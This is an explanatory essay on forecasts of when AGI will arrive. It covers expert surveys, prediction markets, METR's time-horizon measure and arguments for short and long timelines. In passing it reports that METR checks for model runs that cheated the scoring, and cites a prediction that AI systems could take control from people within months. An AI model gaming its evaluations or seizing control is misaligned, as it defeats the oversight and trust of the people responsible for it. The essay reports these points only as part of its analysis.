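The 2023 figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Respondents that year also gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and of FAOL by 2037. AI Impacts shows each question to a random subset of respondents so that it can ask more questions, and 1,714 people answered about HLMI. The results of the December 2024 survey came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the survey's dates and sample.

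Researchers' forecast date for HLMI barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in about a year. According to *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, responses to that survey closed on 3 August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers may well have been reacting to what LLMs turned out to do. But some of the change could reflect new respondents, because AI Impacts invited authors from two leading AI research venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. The forecast moved another five years earlier between 2023 and 2024, and this change is easier to interpret because both surveys drew on the same six venues.

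### From many answers to one date

No survey respondent has to say "2047", and perhaps nobody did. Each respondent supplies three points on a curve. Half of them receive three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give a year for each, and the other half receive three dates and give a probability for each. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, which yields a probability for every year. They then average those probabilities across respondents, so that with n respondents the combined curve is

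F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

where Fᵢ(t) is the probability that respondent i gives to HLMI by year t. The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Suppose there are only two respondents, who give these probabilities:

| Years from now | Respondent A | Respondent B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 20 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 40 | 98% | 30% | 64% |

The survey would report a combined forecast of 20 years, which neither A nor B believes. A thinks HLMI is as likely as not within 10 years, and B thinks it will take more than 40. If B decides that HLMI is impossible, the averages fall to 25%, 45% and 49%, and the combined curve can never rise above 50%, however confident A becomes. Averaging this way lets a group of firm sceptics delay the headline date by decades or centuries, while enthusiasts can bring it forward only as far as the present.

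Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much such choices matter. Replacing AI Impacts' fitted curves with curves that pass through every point hardly changed the combined forecast, though the original curves could fit individual answers poorly. AI Impacts used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters and so usually cannot pass through three points. In one bad case, a respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

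The method of averaging matters more. Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean, and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", so 2073 is best read as showing that the same answers can support a date 26 years later than 2047.

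He also complains that readers see too little of the disagreement. Earlier plots of the results had a narrow band around the combined curve to show how precisely the survey measured the average, but readers can easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot. In Adamczewski's pooled data, a quarter of researchers gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

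### Why tasks and occupations came out 69 years apart

In the 2023 survey, the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2116, although the two are defined as nearly the same event. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should also be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues note that achieving HLMI seems to imply that FAOL has already arrived or is close.

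This gap also appears in the raw answers, so averaging did not create it. Among respondents asked to name the year for a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years away for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. But the disagreement looks larger when expressed in years because the FAOL curve rises slowly. In Adamczewski's reconstruction with AI Impacts' own method, it reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. Respondents therefore gave the automation of all tasks roughly a 50% chance by about 2050, and the automation of all occupations about 20%. The difference is some 30 percentage points, which the FAOL curve takes six decades to close at about half a point a year. The slow rise reflects a split among respondents. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster put the probability of FAOL near zero and another put it near 100%.

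Differences in wording may explain part of the gap. Respondents estimate when machines could take over particular occupations before they reach the FAOL question, so they may have a difficult case in mind, such as surgery. The HLMI question, which asks about "every task", comes without that prompt, and respondents may picture separate pieces of work, mostly of the kind computers already do. It also tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption, which the FAOL question does not. According to Portfolio, the 2024 survey's researchers say it is unclear why the gap is so large, though definitions and wording may both contribute.

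Sarma and colleagues offer a different explanation, that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Their dates for HLMI and FAOL match the survey, but their explanation does not, because respondents to the FAOL question were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. Some may have ignored that instruction, but the 69-year gap still can't be treated as researchers' estimate of how long firms will take to adopt AI once it is capable.

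Articles that quote a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave HLMI alone, one gave both, and none gave FAOL alone. He pools the two questions partly because most readers will remember a single number whatever the researchers do. But a pooled date hides the fact that researchers as a group give incompatible forecasts for nearly the same event, which is the most informative thing about the answers. Adamczewski acknowledges in a footnote that a purist might call expert opinion on the question undefined or unstable. That description seems fair, and it applies equally to the 2047 and 2116 dates.

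### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

A smaller change in wording also moves the dates. These are the median raw answers from 2023, before any fitting or averaging:

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| In how many years will the chance be 10%? | 5 | 40 |
| In how many years will the chance be 50%? | 20 | 70 |
| What is the chance within 10 years? | 10% | 0% |
| What is the chance within 20 years? | 30% | 2% |
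| What is the chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL)? | 50% | 10% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions of a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Those asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving answered 2043, 20 years away. Those asked for the probability of HLMI by a given date gave 30% for 2043 and did not reach 50% until 2063, 40 years away. Because the assignment was random, a difference in expertise probably does not explain the gap. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such wording shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years, but these two medians differ by 20.

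The effect goes in the same direction throughout the survey. For example, the median researcher asked about the year 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by then. Among researchers asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier. Adamczewski doesn't explain the effect. Perhaps people asked for a year look for a plausible date within a few decades, while those asked for a probability can easily express doubt with a low number.

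AI Impacts combines answers to both versions of the question, so its headline date falls between the dates the two versions produce. Müller and Bostrom asked only for years, which tends to produce earlier dates. A journalist who asks an expert "when will we have AGI?" is also asking for a year.

### A question about scaling

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, surveyed 475 people about the future of AI research. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about a method, not about when AGI will arrive. People often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off, but a researcher who expects someone to find a better method next year could belong to the 76%.

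A small poll from October 2026 suggests that some researchers think AGI is here or near and also think that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) gives the results. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years, while only 4% thought it impossible. Together, the first three groups made up 66%. Yet 52% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 18% must have thought both that AGI was here or at most five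 years away and that it required a breakthrough.

The Cybernews survey had only 103 respondents, so its percentages are rough and are no substitute for those from larger surveys. Their overlap with the AAAI result is still useful as a check on it. Doubts about scaling weaken forecasts that rely on scaling alone, but how long AGI takes depends on how soon researchers find whatever else it requires.

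### The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. It collected the forecasts in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It counted a system as AGI if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting contests.

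The 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI will arrive. An 80% chance of arrival this century, multiplied by a 50% chance of arrival by 2050 if it arrives at all, gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Without the assumption, the panel would therefore give AGI an even chance by a date somewhat later than 2050. The 40% figure is approximate, since the medians for the two questions may come from different people.

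AI Impacts' respondents put HLMI at 2042, while the Institute's experts, who answered about sixteen months later and had more recent AI systems to judge from, put their milestone at 2050. This order is odd because the Institute's milestone seems easier. It only requires a system to master office and other non-physical professions, while HLMI includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper as well as better. The definitions therefore cannot explain why HLMI has the earlier date, so the choice of experts and the way of asking must be having a larger effect.

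Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict events, are much earlier. Each question has written rules for deciding whether the event has happened. On 26 July 2026, the site listed forecast dates of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900). According to Sarma and colleagues, the predicted wait on questions of this kind had fallen from about fifty years to about five as of 2025, even where the rules include a robotics test.

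Part of the gap between Metaculus and the surveys comes from the thresholds. Metaculus needs conditions that someone can check, so its questions depend on whether a system passes specified tests. A machine could pass them without being able to do every job, let alone more cheaply than a person. Forecasters also choose whether to take part and which questions to answer, so people who find AGI interesting or think it is imminent may be overrepresented. But they can revise their forecasts whenever news arrives, whereas the AI Impacts figures were more than 18 months old when they appeared.

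Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates deserves more weight because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it independently. The methods differ, but the people using them have seen the same AI systems improve and have often read one another's forecasts. If they are all overreacting to the same products, their agreement adds little support for the earlier dates. Their agreement is better evidence that informed opinion has changed than that the new dates are right.

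### Who answers, and who counts as an expert

Most researchers AI Impacts invites to its surveys do not reply. The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024, when the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 responses remained. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a forum post about the 2023 results, objected that researchers unconcerned about AI's risks may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently.

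Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the team paid respondents about $50 each to attract people with no special interest in it. Almost everyone who started the 2023 survey finished it. About 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe as everyone else, 5%. Grace also cites an analysis in which surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect a response rate of around 10%.

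This answers the objection fairly well for extinction, the critics' main concern. It is weaker evidence on dates, because Grace does not report the same comparison for HLMI. The biases she and her colleagues have identified would mostly make the dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier. The 2024 team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws its names from. These researchers may expect faster progress, and Portfolio reports that the heads of their companies expect far more progress than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

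Whether the survey should include more company researchers depends on what makes someone an expert on this question. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how fast their own work is changing, but their careers, and often their shares, depend on optimism. Academics have less of a stake but see less of this work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), written by an academic, attributes some of academic researchers' caution to the AI winters, which left the field preferring rigorous results to predictions. It also reports that it is now very hard to get AI researchers to name a concrete task that AI surely won't manage soon. If academics' caution is partly a professional habit, their late forecasts for AGI are weaker evidence than they appear.

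Publishing a paper on machine learning also requires no skill at forecasting. Grace accepts that there is little reason to think the survey forecasts are highly reliable and says people should treat them as "rough estimates". She argues that they are worth collecting because governments have to act on some guess about the future of AI, and the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

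### The record of past forecasts

The most quoted finding about past forecasts is that people tend to expect human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they are asked. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found this pattern in published predictions, and Müller and Bostrom warned of a similar tendency to predict it "in 25 years or so". The pattern suggests that forecasters choose dates near enough to interest people but too far off for the forecasters to be proved wrong soon.

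The surveys only partly fit the pattern. AI Impacts' forecasts put HLMI 45 years away in 2016, 38 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The last two figures are in or close to the familiar range, but the first two are far outside it. Between 2016 and 2024 the forecast date moved 19 years earlier, whereas it would have moved eight years later if researchers had always placed AGI the same number of years away. That does not make the new date accurate, but something other than the passage of time evidently influenced researchers' forecasts.

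Repeated revision in one direction is a reason to doubt forecasts. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision, since anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. The AI Impacts dates have moved earlier in every survey since the first. With so few surveys, this could be chance or a response to real surprises, but it could also mean that researchers are adjusting too slowly to new evidence.

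Benchmark results support the last explanation, at least for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In 2026 the Institute concluded from recent benchmark performance that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Only short-term forecasts like these can be scored so far, because none of the headline dates for HLMI or AGI has arrived. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, so its absence by then is almost no evidence of whether they were right.

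Experts' underestimates of benchmark scores are a reason to expect the panel's date of 2050 to be too late. It is harder to say how much too late, because a model with a high benchmark score can still fall far short of the panel's definition of AGI. An expert could be badly wrong about how quickly models will master the tests and still be right that the remaining work will take decades.

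## The case that AGI is a few years away

Most people who expect AGI within a few years rely on one trend, the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Their argument has four premises:

1. The length of task that AI systems can complete is growing exponentially.
2. This growth will continue for at least several more years.
3. A system that can complete very long tasks has the general competence that people mean by AGI.
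4. AI systems that do AI research will make the growth faster still.

AI systems that became excellent at software and machine learning but stayed poor at everything else would not be AGI, but they might be able to design successors that are. If so, the case for AGI within a few years requires AI to master only one kind of work, which is also the kind on which the trend is best measured.

### Who expects it, and when

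In February 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that superintelligence could be two years away, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. NDTV reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts a date not much later than 2027. It also cites Elon Musk's 2024 prediction that AI smarter than the smartest human would arrive within two years, a period that is nearly over. All three run companies that benefit from such expectations.

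Between January and May 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind moved the midpoint of his AGI forecast more than three years earlier. At Davos in January, he forecast AGI in five to ten years and said that AI systems were "nowhere near" the kind of invention he requires of AGI. NDTV reports that by May, after Google's developer conference, he expected AGI by 2029 or 2030. That is consistent with the Stanford forecast that Marcus contrasted with the Davos one. Hassabis may have seen strong results inside Google, or had an easier threshold for AGI in mind by May. Either way, any single date he gives is uncertain by several years.

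Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has moved his forecasts both earlier and later. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how AI might take over AI research and then surpass people. They chose 2027 as the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were somewhat later because they gave some probability to much later years. In November 2025 Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, welcomed Kokotajlo to the camp that did not expect AGI this decade. The next revision put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

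That revision was still being reported as news months later. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. In fact, the 2034 date was for superintelligence, and 2027 had never been his median. He had also already changed direction in April.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier. One reason was that the length of task AI could complete was doubling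 faster than they had thought. Another was Kokotajlo's judgement of how long those tasks need to be. He had believed that an automated coder must be able to do three-year tasks reliably, but he cut this to one year because a new Anthropic model impressed him. If task length doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added forecasts based on companies' revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of about 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That puts the automated coder in spring 2028, close to his April date.

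The largest change came in November, after an outside review of Anthropic's research found a sharp acceleration. Lifland had expected a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, in about 2030, but now expects it in 2027, thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The project's forecasters all think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also predicted very rapid progress and thought that AI systems could take control from people within six to twelve months. thezvi agrees with the direction of these changes but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. All these dates are far earlier than the median forecast in the surveys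 of researchers.

### How METR measures the length of a task

The trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. The time horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an AI system can work unattended. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

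*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests AI models on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can check. To find out how long the tasks take people, METR pays professionals with about five years of experience on average to attempt them as fast as they can. For most tasks, it averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. The model then attempts each task several times with tools for writing and running code, and METR looks for runs in which the model cheated the scoring.

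Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half. METR can read the 80% horizon off the same curve.

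The 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.58, which would give a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% success and 7 seconds at 99%. The 99% figure is an extrapolation that shows how flat the curve is. METR says it would need many more, and much shorter, tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

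A model with a 50% success rate overall can also be reliable on particular tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks the model does reliably can get better results from it than the 50% rate suggests.

When METR published its first results, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the pace may have picked up in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and most of the new values fell within the old margins of error. Kokotajlo now uses a doubling time of four months, and Lifland uses four and a half.

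### From sixteen hours to a working year

METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in March 2026 and put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours". Going from 16 hours to a longer horizon of T hours takes log₂(T/16) doublings. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| Task length | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
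|---|---|---|---|
| Working month | 3.4 | 14 months (May 2027) | 24 months (March 2028) |
| Working year | 7.0 | 28 months (July 2028) | 49 months (April 2030) |

The table's dates are close to those Altman, Amodei and Hassabis give, which helps explain why the trend persuades people. But the trend projects only when a model would have an even chance of completing a well-specified software project that would take an outside contractor a month or a year. It doesn't show that the model could do a year of an employee's job, or any work outside software. METR also wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because it counts only work that can't easily be split into independent pieces.

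Requiring higher reliability delays the projected dates but doesn't rule them out. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours. Starting from four hours instead of sixteen adds two doublings, so a horizon of one working year at 80% success would arrive in March 2029 at the faster pace and June 2031 at the slower one. This assumes that the two horizons grow at the same rate, and METR finds very similar trends for them. The delay would be longer for a job that needs 99% success, but nobody has measured how much longer.

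### Whether the growth is real and will last

The starting point of the table is uncertain. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The longest tasks in the original set take a person about 16 hours. METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if the model often fails some of the tasks, and a very capable model fails too few. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 had already extended past 20 hours because there were so few long tasks.

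Forecasters have tried to get around this limit with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Naam explains that, in past data, each doubling of the 80% horizon went with a rise of about five points on the index. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate extrapolates from a relationship that held for shorter tasks, so it can't confirm that the trend has continued.

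METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises faster than an exponential. It also rejects an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. But the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, and METR points out that small differences in the early data can produce wildly different estimates of its ceiling. The data are therefore consistent with continued growth but don't rule out that it levels off soon.

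Whether progress continues depends on what has been driving it. Companies have greatly increased their spending on AI, but they can't keep increasing it at the same rate forever. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of an AI testing company, told NDTV that original training data is becoming scarce as AI-generated text spreads. Musk had said AI companies ran out of human-written data in 2024, but measured capabilities have kept rising since then, so a shortage has not stopped progress so far. In its November 2026 review of Anthropic, METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. It also said its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work and that it had no confidence in this conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

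The argument can hold even if progress slows a lot. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubled only once a year from now on, then in 2033 models would still reach tasks that take a person a working year. That date would move past the middle of the century only if growth became much slower than one doubling a year or stopped being exponential.

### Whether long tasks amount to general competence

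This premise has the least support, and METR itself gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, so they resemble a recent hire more than an experienced employee. The tasks come mainly from software-related fields. And most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that a computer can't score. METR has found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it.

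*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, published in the newsletter *Second Thoughts* in 2025, argues that people were misreading METR's first results as confirmation that AGI would come within five years. It argues that the study reveals little about AGI, beyond being evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. It points out that by 2018 language models beat people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

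METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looks for the trend in other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, often with less robust data. Time horizons in these fields also grew exponentially, but from very different levels. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

If AI is weaker in some fields but improving at the same rate in all of them, the weaker fields would only delay AGI. A field where AI has a horizon ten times shorter is 3.3 doublings behind, which is 13 months at a four-month doubling time and 23 months at seven. Even a field that is a thousand times behind would reach the leading field's current level in about three to six years. An ability that isn't improving at all is a more serious problem for the argument. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories on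 the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, so there is no upward trend to project for that ability until someone finds a way to start improving it.

Data from inside AI companies now allow a more direct comparison with real work. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its models succeed at internal research tasks of different lengths, and it updated them in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period. Naam calculates that the models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Converting benchmark results into METR's time horizons gives estimates 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one.

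Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project may finish a task up to ten times faster, so a task that METR would list at 160 minutes might take the company's own researcher 16. That could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. The rest presumably reflects the messiness of real work.

Even the full 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month pace, and Naam acknowledges that exponential growth makes up such differences quickly. His stronger claim is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either the METR trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening and the dates in the table won't apply to real work.

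But a few months of data from one company are weak evidence for a growth rate. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks, which would keep success rates down even as the models improve. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are cleaner than real ones. A fixed set of messy tasks, timed with people who know the project, would test this premise much better than either source.

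### AI research and the intelligence explosion

In the current version of I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, AI first speeds up the people who write code and run experiments. It then becomes good enough to choose which experiments to run, and finally it does all of the research. Each generation would help build the next one sooner. People who study this often say that the main thing humans still contribute is "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing.

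Faster research doesn't guarantee an explosion, because the next improvement may also be harder to find. Suppose one step of progress takes 12 months and makes research twice as fast, but the next step needs 1.5 times as much work. That step takes 12 × 1.5/2 = 9 months, the one after it takes about 7, and if the pattern held, any number of steps would fit into

12 / (1 − 0.75) = 48 months.

If each step instead needed 2.5 times as much work as the last, the steps would take 12, 15 and then about 19 months, and progress would slow even though AI kept making researchers faster. The time needed to train models and run experiments would limit how short the steps could get, but the dispute is largely about which of these cases is closer to reality.

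The best outside evidence is METR's review of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, which led Lifland to change his date. METR spent about 11 weeks working with the company's internal data and interviewed its staff. It found that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the current pace at about double the old one and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that without AI the pace would have been roughly 1.2 times the old one.

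This was more than specialists had expected. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's published estimates had been at least 1.5 times for one model and 1.7 for a later one. METR's estimate is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released.

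The number may overstate real improvement because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. Infobae also reports METR's own caveat that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other inputs, such as more staff or more computing power for experiments, could still have contributed.

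Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its team disagreed on some points, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Lifland says METR's report was the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's new forecasts, so those forecasts depend heavily on evidence the public hasn't seen.

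Anthropic's employees report far larger effects. In informal polls, those using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considers this very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also found that a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report provided little evidence, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions.

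Even if the employees are right about their own work, a 12-fold gain on some tasks is compatible with a doubling overall. If AI speeds up a share p of the work 12 times and leaves the rest alone, the total speed-up is

1 / [(1 − p) + p/12]

which equals 2 when p is about 55%. In that case, making the AI infinitely fast at the same tasks would raise the total only to about 2.2. A much larger speed-up would require AI to take over the remaining 45%, which presumably includes much of the research taste.

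This also helps reconcile Anthropic's figures with Naam's. Staff told METR that people still direct the research and use AI mainly as an assistant. An assistant that handles thousands of 16-minute tasks can greatly speed up a laboratory without being able to run a project alone. The speed-up at Anthropic is therefore not evidence that AI can already do long research tasks, which it would need to do for an intelligence explosion to continue without human researchers. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

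If the acceleration is real and carries over to time horizons, their doubling time would fall from four months to about two, and the seven doublings from 16 hours to a working year would take about 14 months instead of 28. Nobody has measured whether time horizons have sped up in this way, and METR's current tasks are too short to show it.

The shortest forecasts also assume that companies develop AI as fast as they can. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. If the companies do slow down, AGI could arrive well after 2027, even if the forecasters are right about what is technically possible.

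## The case that AGI is still far off

The best-known critics of short timelines don't think AGI is very far away. Marcus accepts a range of 2031 to 2036. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led work on self-driving cars at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade off. In 2024 Yann LeCun expected human-level AI to take several years and perhaps a decade. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, as Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. All these dates are earlier than the medians in the latest surveys of researchers.

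People often conflate two arguments for expecting a long wait. One is that current methods lack some ability that more scaling won't supply. The other is that AI may become very capable soon, but firms and institutions will take decades to make full use of it. Neither implies the other, since AGI could arrive long before it changed the economy, and today's models could spread to every office without becoming AGI.

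### Models of the physical world

LeCun thinks LLMs lack a "world model", an internal model that predicts how the world will change, including in response to the system's own actions. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes how a machine could use one to plan. It would imagine a series of actions, predict the result, score it against its goals, and look for a better series before acting. In his view, an LLM only continues a text one word at a time, so it can write out a plan without having tested it.

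LeCun doubts that scaling will fix this, partly because text leaves out most of what children learn by watching. In 2024 he estimated that a large LLM learns from about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly fifty times as much, based on some 16,000 waking hours at 20 megabytes a second. But much of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and children born blind still develop general intelligence, which weakens the comparison.

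He also argues that errors accumulate. If each word has a chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, an answer of 100 words stays correct 37% of the time, and one of 500 words less than 1% of the time. But LeCun's formula applies only if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. Current models often do recover. When programming, for example, a model can run its code, read the error message and try again. Without that ability, it would have almost no chance at a task that takes a person 16 hours, yet Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon was at least that long. The formula is still a good reason for caution about work where nothing alerts the model to its mistakes.

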